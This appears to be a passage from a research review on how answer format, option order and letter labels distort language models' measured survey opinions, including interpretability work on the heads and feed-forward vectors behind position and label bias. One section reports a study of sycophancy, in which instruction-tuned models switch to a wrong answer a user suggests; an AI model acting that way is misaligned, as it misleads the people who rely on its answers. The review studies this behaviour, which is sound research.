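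A few studies have changed the answer format while keeping the model and the propositions the same. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models took the Political Compass Test either by choosing a letter directly or by writing a reply first and then choosing the letter that matched it. With ordinary chat replies, scores were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than with direct letter answers, but these differences could be due to chance. When the Qwen models reasoned before replying, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompt configurations per model matched exactly, so the sizes are uncertain. The economic shift went in the opposite direction from the one in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, so there is no standard correction for turning a letter score into a free-text score.

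Another comparison, of Qwen's replies with and without reasoning, had many more matched prompts. Reasoning roughly halved the area over which a model's scores scattered when the prompt changed, and it moved the average economic score 0.33 points to the left. The scores with reasoning were therefore more stable but reflected a slightly different position, though the two modes also ran with different sampling settings.

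Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Three of the tested models, Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout, also served as judges and scored the free-text replies on the same five-point scale as the multiple-choice answers. Across the seven open-weight models, scores from the two formats correlated at 0.58. Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring, so even a model with identical views in both formats would sometimes have seemed to contradict itself. Any two judges agreed on whether a reply from the open-weight models was for, neutral or against only 70% to 78% of the time. In a sample of 200 replies, the judges' median score fell on the same side as the human consensus 80.5% of the time.

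Which format gave steadier answers depended on the test. When the researchers replaced a politically loaded term with its rival, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", the open-weight models switched sides in 24.0% of the multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of the written ones. For the three closed models, the rates were 7.3% and 1.2%. The written rates depend on the judge, and for the open-weight models they ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%. But when a question contained a politically slanted assumption, the written answers shifted more than the letters in eight of the ten models. A model writing a paragraph can accept the assumption and argue from it. Repeating the same prompt gave more consistent answers by letter, as one would expect, since free text can vary in more ways.

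Barmettler's own experiment shows that changing the questions can also change a political score, even when both sets have fixed answer options. Eight leading models answered a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire on a four-point scale from yes to no, then voted yes or no on up to 48 real Swiss referenda. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and tended to agree less with parties further to the right, with an average correlation of −0.77 between a party's left-right position and a model's agreement with it. On the referenda, the correlation was +0.34, and five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. Barmettler warns against reading too much into the size of the change, because the scale also went from four points to two.

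Two of the models mostly voted no. Grok 4.20 approved 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large approved 8, and they rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler calls this an aversion to change. But a bias toward the word "no", like the one Huang found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, would give the same result. The experiment asked about each proposal in only one direction, so it can't rule this out.

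### Survey scales and cover letters

The effect of the reply format on a model's average answer is easier to judge when compared with a difference between people. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, took 180 questions with four-point scales from international opinion surveys, all answered by people in the same 15 countries. They gave the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They varied the direction of the scale, so that 1 meant "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other, and whether the model had to reply with the number alone or with the text of the option.

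Khan and colleagues converted the answers to a range from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts caused by the format with the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. The format shifts were often larger, so reversing the scale could change which country a model appears closest to. Because reversing the scale changes both the position and the number of each option, the result does not separate position effects from label effects.

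Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a task that did not ask about values. They had GPT-4o rewrite real cover letters in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six dimensions that researchers use to compare national cultures. In one condition, a model saw both letters and rated its preference on a scale from "strongly prefer" one to "strongly prefer" the other. In the other, it rated separately how likely it would be to select each candidate, and the researchers took the difference between the ratings.

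Comparing two letters directly and rating them separately gave significantly different preferences on three of the six dimensions. The largest effect was 0.168 on a scale from −1 to 1, for indulgent versus restrained tone. Preferences from direct comparison were more spread out and more often extreme, while separate ratings stayed closer to neutral. A comparison always puts one letter before the other, which allows a position effect that separate ratings avoid. It also makes small differences between the letters more noticeable, as it does for people.

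Having the model give reasons before rating mattered more than whether it rated items one at a time or in pairs. Giving reasons changed the preference significantly on three dimensions, by as much as 0.770 for letters with a long-term or a short-term outlook. Changing the number of points on the scale had much smaller effects, all below 0.1. In a separate test about the value of human lives, the result also depended on whether GPT-4o could say it had no preference.

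### Why some studies find consistent answers

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations, and checked them by hand. The models answered by letter and in free text, and Llama 3 judged which side each text supported. Large models, with at least 34 billion parameters, were relatively consistent between the two formats, between paraphrases and between related questions. On a measure of inconsistency with a maximum of 0.46, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 on related questions, compared with 0.29 for people. People answered only the multiple-choice questions, so the study could not compare them with the models on consistency between formats.

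Model size explains part of the difference from the 2024 Political Compass results. Moore and colleagues found an order bias in most of the smaller models they tried, and did not study whether their findings held at smaller sizes. Röttger and colleagues ran their free-text comparison on a model with 7 billion parameters and on GPT-3.5. In *My Answer is C*, the mismatch was four fifths smaller in the largest Llama 2 than in the smallest.

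Consistency also depends on the topic. The models in Moore and colleagues' study were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on the uncontroversial topics, but the difference for GPT-4o was only about 17%. The Political Compass Test consists largely of disputed propositions. Results also varied among controversial topics, with Llama 3 having an inconsistency of about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. An average over many topics can hide the few on which a model has no settled answer.

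The studies also measure consistency differently. Röttger and colleagues counted propositions on which the majority answer flipped. Moore and colleagues used a measure based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two whole distributions of answers and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The table applies both approaches to three invented cases, each with two possible answers.

| Supports the topic by letter | Supports the topic in free text | Does the majority answer flip? | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
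|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | yes | 0.007 |
| 99% | 60% | no | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0% | yes | 1 |

In the first case, the model contradicts itself if we count flips but is almost perfectly consistent if we measure divergence. Divergence describes the model better, because it is close to undecided both times. However, a model can also score well on divergence by never leaning far toward either side. Moore and colleagues found that base models were more consistent than their instruction-tuned versions on related questions, but this could happen if the base models spread their answers evenly and had no stable opinions.

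A third way is to compare rankings. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models two-option scenarios about cultural values. The models kept much the same order when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, although individual scores could move by more than 20% of the scale. The measurement is therefore stable for ranking models but not for finding where a single model stands.

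Free text can also reveal a stronger leaning than letters do. *Break the Checkbox*, by Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, found that models matched cultural values more closely when they did not have to choose an option, and that reordering the options led to inconsistent answers. A bias toward an option's position or letter adds noise unrelated to culture, so removing the list could make a real pattern easier to see. Free text can also show a weaker leaning. Didenko and colleagues mention that CDEval, an earlier benchmark paper, checked six free-text answers by GPT-4 and found that five were balanced. Whether free text strengthens or weakens a leaning probably depends on whether the prompt invites the model to take a side.

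The weakest agreement comes from a comparison that changes the task as well as the format. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a benchmark that compared the values models reported on a questionnaire with those they expressed when completing described situations in free text. Across 14 models, the median rank correlation was 0.04, close to zero. Rating oneself and responding to a situation are different tasks, so the results may differ for reasons other than format, as they can in people. With agreement this low, a questionnaire score is a poor guide to what a model will write for a user, even if the score hardly changes when the options are reordered.

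## Where inside the model do position and label biases come from?

Researchers have traced position and label biases to a small number of components, mostly in the second half of the network. Some of these components raise the score of a letter such as "A" whatever the question, and others favor the first or last item in a list. It is much less clear why training produces these biases. There is some evidence for each of three candidate causes: the frequency of letters in the training text, the design of the network, and the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

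### Heads, feed-forward layers and the running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and each head computes weights that set how much it takes from each one. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and their output is a sum m₁v₁ + … + mₙvₙ, in which the value vectors v are fixed after training and the coefficients m depend on the text. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

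Because the total is a sum, a researcher can estimate each component's direct effect, which is how much it adds to the scores of "A" and "B". Components also affect the answer indirectly, through later layers, so researchers use activation patching as well. They run the model on two prompts, copy a component's output from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

### From the content to the letter

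To answer a lettered question, a model has to choose an option, find its letter, and give that letter the highest score. Matching options to letters is called symbol binding. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, showed that a model can lack this skill even when it knows some of the answers. They tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU, where chance is 25%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, but 26% when they compared those of the letters. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 65% with the texts and 68% with the letters. If a model cannot bind symbols, its choice of letter gives almost no information about the options, and a survey based on those letters will mostly record position and label effects.

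In the 70-billion-parameter model, 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Among them were "correct letter" heads, which at the last token put most of their attention weight on the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. An earlier head moves the information they need from the text of the correct option to the last token.

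Lieberum and colleagues also examined how a correct letter head finds its letter. The head seems to use two features, one that marks a token as a label and one that encodes its place in the list, such as "third item". This explanation only partly accounted for the head's behavior when the labels were random letters. If it is roughly right, a model finds the letter partly by its place in the list, which could let position affect the answer.

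Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used activation patching to find where newer open models choose the answer letter. They gave each model two versions of a question, with the correct answer at "A" in one and at "B" in the other. They copied the state at the last token from the "B" run into the "A" run, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the answer switched from "A" to "B" at layer 24, and one attention head accounted for most of the switch. Later heads widened the gap between the chosen letter's score and the others, while the feed-forward layers raised the scores of all four letters together.

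Olmo needed more layers to identify unfamiliar labels. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, it at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right set only at layer 29. Layer 29 also mattered most when the researchers patched between letters and numbers while keeping the answer's position the same. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol printed there. If so, position and label biases could enter at different layers of the same model.

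Label choice also matters in models that process images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) measured how sharply the copying heads concentrate on one label, using the gap between their top two attention weights. Label sets with a larger gap also gave higher accuracy. This fits Brucks and Toubia's finding that GPT-4 relied more on position when symbols replaced the letters.

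The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* suggests that three Llama 3 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, do much of the choosing at the end of the prompt. Nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the correct letter whether the question came before or after the options. When the question comes last, a model cannot store a correctness score on each option as it reads it, as one theory holds, because it has not yet read the question. The evidence covers only direct effects.

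Wiegreffe and colleagues also followed symbol binding through training, using a task that only asks for the letter of a color already stated in the prompt. The accuracy of Olmo's base model rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. The scores of the four letters were close together at first and moved apart with further training. Even in the finished model, they stayed close on harder questions, so a constant bias toward one letter can determine the answer.

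### GPT-2 and the letter "A"

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) looked for the source of such a bias in GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used five sets of questions with two to five options and left out every question whose correct answer was "A", so every "A" a model gave was an error. GPT-2 Large answered "A" at least 97.6% of the time on all five sets. The smallest model answered "A" between 32% and 63% of the time, depending on the set, and the largest, GPT-2 XL, between 17% and 98%. The bias persisted when the options were random strings or words, especially in the two largest models.

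Li and Gao used the logit lens, a technique that converts the output of individual components into token scores. A few value vectors in late feed-forward layers stood out. In GPT-2 Large, one vector in layer 34 most strongly raised the scores of tokens such as "A", "An" and other strings that begin with "A". Vectors in the other models raised "a", "an" and "the". The models may have learned these vectors because such words are common in ordinary text, and the pull toward option "A" may be a side effect.

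To test the vectors, Li and Gao edited one of them, subtracting the direction for "A" and adding eight times the direction for the correct letter. GPT-2 Small then answered 100% of the affected questions correctly on all five sets, including school science questions. A model this small almost certainly does not know all those answers, so the accuracy must come largely from the letter that the edit added. The experiment shows that a single vector can control the answer, but it is weak evidence about how the model would answer without its bias.

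Li and Gao also edited attention heads by swapping a head's weight on "A" with its weight on the correct letter. In GPT-2 Medium, this corrected more than 90% of the answers on one two-option task but at most 28% on the other four sets. They concluded that feed-forward layers matter more than heads here. But the comparison is uneven because only the feed-forward edit wrote the correct letter directly into the model.

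### Separate components for the letter and the position

In Li and Gao's tests of GPT-2, "A" was always the first option, so they could not separate label bias from position bias. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) found both biases in Llama-2 7B. They added up what the feed-forward vectors contribute to each letter without any input, and the total favored "A". They also found an attention head that favored the first option even after they reordered the options.

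The same method works for words. The feed-forward vectors favored "positive" over "negative" and, by a wider margin, "good" over "bad", but they favored "disappointed" over "satisfied". The frequency of each answer in a sentiment test followed the same pattern. Another head, number 29 in layer 16, explained a recency bias, a tendency to repeat the answer from the last worked example in the prompt. It gave the last example more weight whichever example that was, while head 19 in the same layer weighted the examples about equally on average and tended to favor the one with the right answer for the question.

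Zhou and colleagues then masked biased components by setting their contribution to zero. They counted a component as biased if it affected the answer labels, favored some of them, and barely changed from one question to the next. Masking raised average accuracy on 12 tasks from 67.1% to 70.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 75.5% in the 13-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, accuracy varied with the choice, order and format of the examples by 8 to 26 points before masking and by less than 4 afterward.

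The gains on multiple-choice exams were smaller, from 41.7% to 44.8% on MMLU and from 51.9% to 53.1% on the science test ARC. Nearly all of the gain came from the heads, since masking only heads gave 44.7% and 53.0%, while masking only feed-forward vectors gave 42.6% and 51.9%. So heads mattered more in Llama-2, the opposite of what Li and Gao reported for GPT-2. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of bias, because it can rise while much of the bias toward "A" remains.

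Masking a head can show that a model's answers depend on it, but not what it computes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this on arithmetic and similar tasks in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing a Qwen head damaged answers about clock times, and restoring its activation repaired most of the damage. Quirke then moved activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control with no change of operation raised it by 1.34. The activation carried general context from its prompt rather than "addition". A head that seems to encode "first option" could also carry only general context, though Quirke did not study multiple-choice bias.

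### Removing bias at the output

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, compared average internal states instead of looking for individual heads. They asked models the same question with the options in different orders and subtracted the average state for right answers from the average for wrong ones. Because the question stays the same, the difference should mostly reflect the order. Averaged over 32 questions, this difference was largest in the final layers. The researchers then set to zero the 32 rows of the output matrix that interacted most strongly with the difference (128 rows for the Bloomz model), about 0.002% of the model's weights.

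They also tried adding "I don't know" to the options. The researchers still took the most probable of the original options as the model's answer, so the model could not choose "I don't know". The table shows accuracy on ARC, followed by a measure of bias in parentheses. This measure is the standard deviation of the accuracies for "A", "B", "C" and "D" divided by their average, so 0 means the model is equally accurate wherever the correct answer is.

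| Model | Unchanged | Rows removed | "I don't know" added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 52.3% (0.56) | 56.7% (0.43) | 60.7% (0.36) | 65.3% (0.26) |
| Bloomz 7B | 43.9% (0.46) | 46.8% (0.35) | 48.9% (0.59) | 48.8% (0.21) |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% (0.16) | 67.2% (0.16) | 69.8% (0.11) | 69.5% (0.11) |

Removing rows helped the two more biased models and did nothing for Mistral, which already had little bias. The extra option helped all three, though Bloomz became less even across the letters. The extra option also raised accuracy on ARC for two commercial models, where the researchers could change only the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku rose from 65.3% to 71.4%, and Claude 3 Sonnet from 86.9% to 87.6%.

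Choi and colleagues added the "I don't know" option because the models were more biased on questions they got wrong, so a way to express uncertainty might help. But on another exam, an extra option reading "I know the answer" also raised Llama-3's score, from 41.8% to 45.6%. Adding only "I don't know" raised it to 47.3%. Part of the gain may therefore come from having another item in the list.

Llama-3's bias also depended on how the researchers recorded the answer. When they let it write a reply and matched the text to the options, it scored 65.7% on ARC with a bias of 0.09, without any change to the weights or the list of options. This reduced the bias more than removing rows and adding an option together did. The other two models did not improve this way, and Mistral's accuracy fell to 55.2%. For Llama-3, much of the bias in the final layers seems to affect the probability of the first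 letter more than the written choice.

### Is "A" simply a common token?

A model trained on text where "A" appears more often than "D" might give "A" a higher score by default. Two findings fit this explanation: some GPT-2 vectors raise the score of "A" along with those of "an" and "the", and Zhou and colleagues found a preference for "A" in the feed-forward layers without any input. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which favors "A" at layer 20 before settling on the right letter. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid "D" on questions about teaching, though this could equally be because "D" comes last in the list.

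Letter frequency in the training text cannot be the whole explanation. In Choi and colleagues' study, Llama-3 favored "D", and Zheng and colleagues had already found that models of different sizes trained on the same text favored different letters. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that when models saw the answer options of legal questions without the questions, their preferences depended mainly on position and secondarily on the label.

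The bias can also appear without labels. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where the models put the correct answer. Llama models favored "A", Qwen3 and DeepSeek models "B", and Gemini models "B" and "C". When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answer moved toward the first position, whereas a preference for a common letter would have disappeared.

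Tang and colleagues could partly predict the position of the correct answer from the internal state of the open models they examined, before the model had written any options. In Llama-3.2-3B, they changed this state by adding the average difference between the states for questions with the answer at "B" and those with the answer at "A". At the most effective layer, this moved more than 22% of the answers from "A" to "B".

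Choi and colleagues suggest that training text may also cause position effects, because models may pick up the order effects of the people who wrote it. None of these studies tested this by changing the training text of a full-size model.

### Does the network favor early tokens by design?

Each token in a language model can take information only from itself and the tokens before it, a restriction called the causal mask. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the mask favors early tokens more as a network gets deeper. To see why, suppose a text has three tokens, and each takes equal amounts of information from itself and every earlier token. The table shows where the third token's information comes from after one, two and three layers.

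| Layers | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

After one layer, half of the information in the second token already comes from the first, so when the third token draws on the second, it also gets more information from the first. With enough layers, the share from the first token approaches 100%. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks made only of attention layers whose weights stay within certain bounds.

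Real models also need to represent the order of tokens, and the common methods favor nearby tokens. One of them, the decay mask, reduces attention exponentially with distance at a rate m. After t layers, the distance with the most influence is approximately

x* = t / (eᵐ − 1).

With m = 0.5, this is about 12 tokens back in an 8-layer network and 49 tokens back in a 32-layer one. Faster decay favors recent tokens, and more layers favor early ones. Rotary encoding, which many current models use, has a similar but much weaker effect.

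Wu and colleagues tested the theory by training small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. The match's position was random during training, so the data had no position bias, but the networks still found early items more reliably, especially when they had more layers. Both the decay mask and rotary encoding reduced this effect. In another experiment, the match was always first or last during training. A network with only the causal mask learned to favor the first position but not the last, while networks with position encodings learned to favor both ends and did worse in the middle. Both the training data and the architecture therefore contributed to position bias.

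The theory does not fully explain position bias among answer options. The first token in a prompt usually belongs to the instructions, and the options come much later, where position encodings have the opposite effect. The theory also predicts a single direction of bias for a given model design, but Labruna and colleagues found that the same models favored the first option on some questions and the second on others. Architecture probably makes some position bias easy to learn, while the direction of that bias depends on training and the prompt.

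### Tuning after pretraining

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested seven cues that push a model toward a wrong letter, such as a user saying "I think the answer is C", examples in the prompt with wrong answers, or a made-up earlier reply from the model. They counted "flips", in which the model answered a question correctly without the cue but chose the suggested wrong letter with it.

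| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base models almost never followed the cues. Qwen was the exception, perhaps because its developers used instruction-tuned models to filter and write part of its pretraining text, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this. For OLMo 2, they could also test versions released between stages of tuning. The flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage, when the model learned from example responses.

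To find the biases inside the tuned models, the researchers took a model's average internal state when it followed a cue and subtracted its average state when it resisted one. This gave one direction for each bias. On question sets not used to compute it, the direction distinguished followed cues from resisted ones with average scores of 0.69 to 0.82 for the five models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal was strongest between 55% and 74% of the way through the layers.

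Subtracting the direction while the model answered corrected between 7% (Llama) and 20% (Qwen) of flips and left at least 90% of the already correct answers correct. A random direction of the same strength corrected fewer than 5% of flips, so the bias direction does affect the answers, though most flips remained. The directions for different biases overlapped strongly in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama, so a correction for one bias may not work well for another.

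These results apply to position bias only by analogy. Gupta and colleagues left out the position test in the benchmark they used, because it has a different format in which the model judges responses. Evidence from other kinds of question is mixed. Cheung and colleagues found a bias toward "no" only in the chat-tuned Llama 3.1, while *RBCorr* found that tuned models favored particular labels less. Tuning may strengthen responses to cues and to words such as "no" while weakening a default preference for a letter.

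### From quizzes to opinions

Most of these methods need an answer key, which opinion questions don't have. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only questions that the model answered correctly. Choi and colleagues subtracted the model's internal states for right answers from those for wrong ones, and Gupta and colleagues defined a flip as a change from a right answer to a wrong one. For opinions, a researcher could instead compare questions on which the model gives the same answer whatever the order of the options with questions on which its answer follows the position, but none of these studies did so.

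Quiz results could also understate how much the biased components matter, because format effects are strongest when no option has a clear lead. A component that hardly affects exam answers could therefore decide the answer to a question about values when the model is nearly neutral. The vectors that contribute to the word "no" would be a natural place to look, since Zhou and colleagues' sum over the feed-forward layers should work for "yes" and "no" as it does for "good" and "bad".

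Another limitation is that researchers have only examined the internals of models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most of the interventions were on models with 13 billion or fewer. Outside researchers cannot mask heads in the closed frontier models that many opinion studies test, because the weights are not public. Those models also often reason before they answer, but most of these experiments study a letter given immediately. In a pilot test by Gupta and colleagues with step-by-step reasoning, the direction for each bias was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the one they had found for immediate answers.

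## What is left of survey opinions once option order is averaged out?

Averaging out option order leaves almost no survey opinions in base models released up to 2024. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 language models survey questions with the options in every order, up to a maximum number of orders, and averaged the results. After averaging, the base models gave each option about the same share, whatever the question. The instruction-tuned models kept some leanings, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to people's answers. Many newer tuned models err in the opposite direction by giving one answer nearly every time, and most studies of them do not show whether that answer would stay the same if the options were reordered.

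### Forty-three models and a census questionnaire

In the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau asks people each year about themselves and their households. The 2019 data cover about 3.2 million people, so the human figures are very precise. Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues chose 25 questions on subjects such as sex, schooling, health insurance, disability, military service, work and income, and replaced numerical answers with ranges. They tested models including GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4, and those of known size had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. They used the standard survey prompt and read off the first-token probabilities of the answer letters.

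The first test kept the options in the census order. How widely people's answers are spread varies a great deal from question to question. The population splits almost evenly by sex, for example, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The base models did not show this contrast, although a model that had learned such facts from its training text would. The spread of their answers, measured by entropy, depended mostly on the model. It was similar on all the questions for any given model and rose with the logarithm of the model's size.

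### Measuring the pull toward "A"

The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the letters. To test this, they shuffled the options, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and calculated each model's A-bias:

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k.

A-bias measures how far P("A"), the probability of "A" averaged over the orders, is from 1/k, where k is the number of options. Shuffling puts every option next to "A" equally often, so a model that responds only to content has an A-bias of zero, however strong its opinion. For example, if it gives X 80% of the probability in both orders of a two-option question, "A" gets 80% when X comes first and 20% when X comes second, an average of 50%. A model that always answers "A" has an A-bias of 0.5 on a two-option question and 0.8 on a five-option one.

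All the models had a substantial bias toward answering "A". Those with a few billion parameters or fewer nearly always gave the same letter, and tuning made little difference to the strength of the bias.

Because "A" always came first, this measure combines the label effect with the position effect. A follow-up on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA models also shuffled the letters. Most questions showed both effects significantly. The label effect was more common, and the position effect shrank more as the models got larger.

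They also tested whether the label effect arises because many English sentences begin with the word "A". Even more begin with "I", so they replaced the label "B" with "I", and the small models then preferred "I". This is more direct evidence for the word-frequency explanation than the overlap between "A" and "an" inside GPT-2, though it applies only to small base models. When the researchers used letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, the label effect weakened somewhat and the position effect grew. Brucks and Toubia saw the same two changes when they replaced letters with symbols.

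### What averaging does to an answer

In a question with k options, each option is labeled "A" in 1/k of the possible orders. A model that always answers "A" therefore has an adjusted response of 1/k for every option. A model that answers based on content keeps its preference, because it chooses the same option in every order.

Many models do some of both. Suppose a model answers "A" a fraction w of the time regardless of the question, and otherwise chooses a particular option with probability c because of its content. Its adjusted share for that option is

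w/k + (1 − w)c.

The table applies this to two options, X and Y, with c equal to 80% for X.

| Behavior | Chooses X when X is "A" | Chooses X when X is "B" | Adjusted share of X | A-bias | Normalized entropy after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| Answers "A" three times in four, otherwise follows content | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 0.375 | 0.98 |
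| Always follows content | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.72 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The models in the second and third rows have the same content preference, but the format hides most of it in the second. Averaging removes the pull toward "A" but does not recover the answers that the pull changed. Averaging the log-odds, as in Huang's logistic model, would give about 69% for the second row, which is closer to 80% but still too low.

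Normalized entropy also changes little near its maximum. A 60% to 40% split has a normalized entropy of 0.97, which is hard to tell from 1 on a graph. An adjusted entropy close to 1 rules out strong leanings in the adjusted response, but not mild ones.

### The adjusted answers

After averaging over option order, the base models' normalized entropy was approximately 1 on every question and at every size. The relationship between size and entropy disappeared, which means it had come from A-bias. Before averaging, small models had low entropy because they nearly always answered "A", and larger models had higher entropy because they did so less often. On the models with downloadable weights, eight alternative prompts led to the same conclusions. These included an interview format, second-person questions, and a sentence explaining that the question came from the American Community Survey.

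The instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question. Their adjusted answers were usually still more spread out than the US population's, and tuning did not consistently bring them closer to the census. Only the larger models clearly improved. GPT-4 came closest to the human figures, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

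GPT-4's figures are less exact than those of the open models because OpenAI revealed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. For any answer letter not among those five, the researchers filled in the highest probability it could have had. If anything, this makes GPT-4's answers look more evenly spread across the options than they were.

In another test, the models filled in whole questionnaires, with their earlier answers included in the prompt. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell these questionnaires from real census records. It was right more than 90% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing, whether or not the options were shuffled. Real answers depend on each other, as age and employment do. Williams and colleagues found a similar gap on the World Values Survey, where neither a demographic description in the prompt nor fine-tuning on a group's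 Reddit posts reproduced the correlations between people's answers to different questions.

### Why evenly split groups seem "aligned"

Studies of alignment with human opinion usually measure how close a model's answer distribution is to that of a group of people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a model M that gives option i the probability mᵢ and a group G that gives it gᵢ, the divergence is

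KL(M‖G) = m₁ log(m₁/g₁) + … + mₖ log(mₖ/gₖ).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The table compares five imaginary groups with two models, one that always splits its answers evenly and one that chooses X 80% of the time.

| Group's answers (X / Y) | Group's normalized entropy | Divergence of the even model | Divergence of the 80% model |
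|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 20 / 80 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 95 / 5 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The even model is equally far from the third and fourth groups, although they hold opposite opinions. Its distance from a group depends only on how lopsided the group's answers are, so ranking the groups by their similarity to this model would give no information about the model's views. The 80% model is close to one of the two opposed groups and far from the other.

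The link with entropy is exact when the group comes first in the divergence. If U is the uniform distribution, every option has probability 1/k, and the formula reduces to

KL(G‖U) = log k × (1 − H),

where H is the group's normalized entropy. For the 80/20 group, this is 0.693 × 0.278 = 0.193 nats. The paper prints k in place of log k, which would give 0.556, but the argument does not depend on this slip. The study's alignment measure puts the model first, and the same group is then 0.223 nats from the even model. In that direction, options that a group rarely chooses count heavily, so with three or more options the divergence follows entropy closely without being fixed by it.

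Across the 50 states in the census data, a model seemed more similar to a state's population the more evenly the state's residents had answered. All the models tended to rank the states by similarity in the same way, whether or not the answer options were shuffled. Shuffling did remove most of the differences between the models.

### Which groups OpinionQA's models resembled

Santurkar and colleagues used OpinionQA to ask which Americans language models represent. They reported that base models were most similar to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Among the groups the models represented poorly were people over 65 and widowed people. OpenAI's tuned models shifted toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups. These results may reflect who writes the text that models learn from and who rates their answers during tuning.

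Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors repeated the analysis on about 1,500 Pew questions of the same kind, with 60 demographic groups. People with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers in their categories of income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and widowed people had the least even answers in theirs. Within each category, a model that ignored the questions and spread its answers evenly would therefore most resemble the groups with the most even answers and least resemble those with the least even answers. The researchers found the same relationship between similarity and entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread, in about 2,300 questions from international surveys, using national populations instead of demographic groups.

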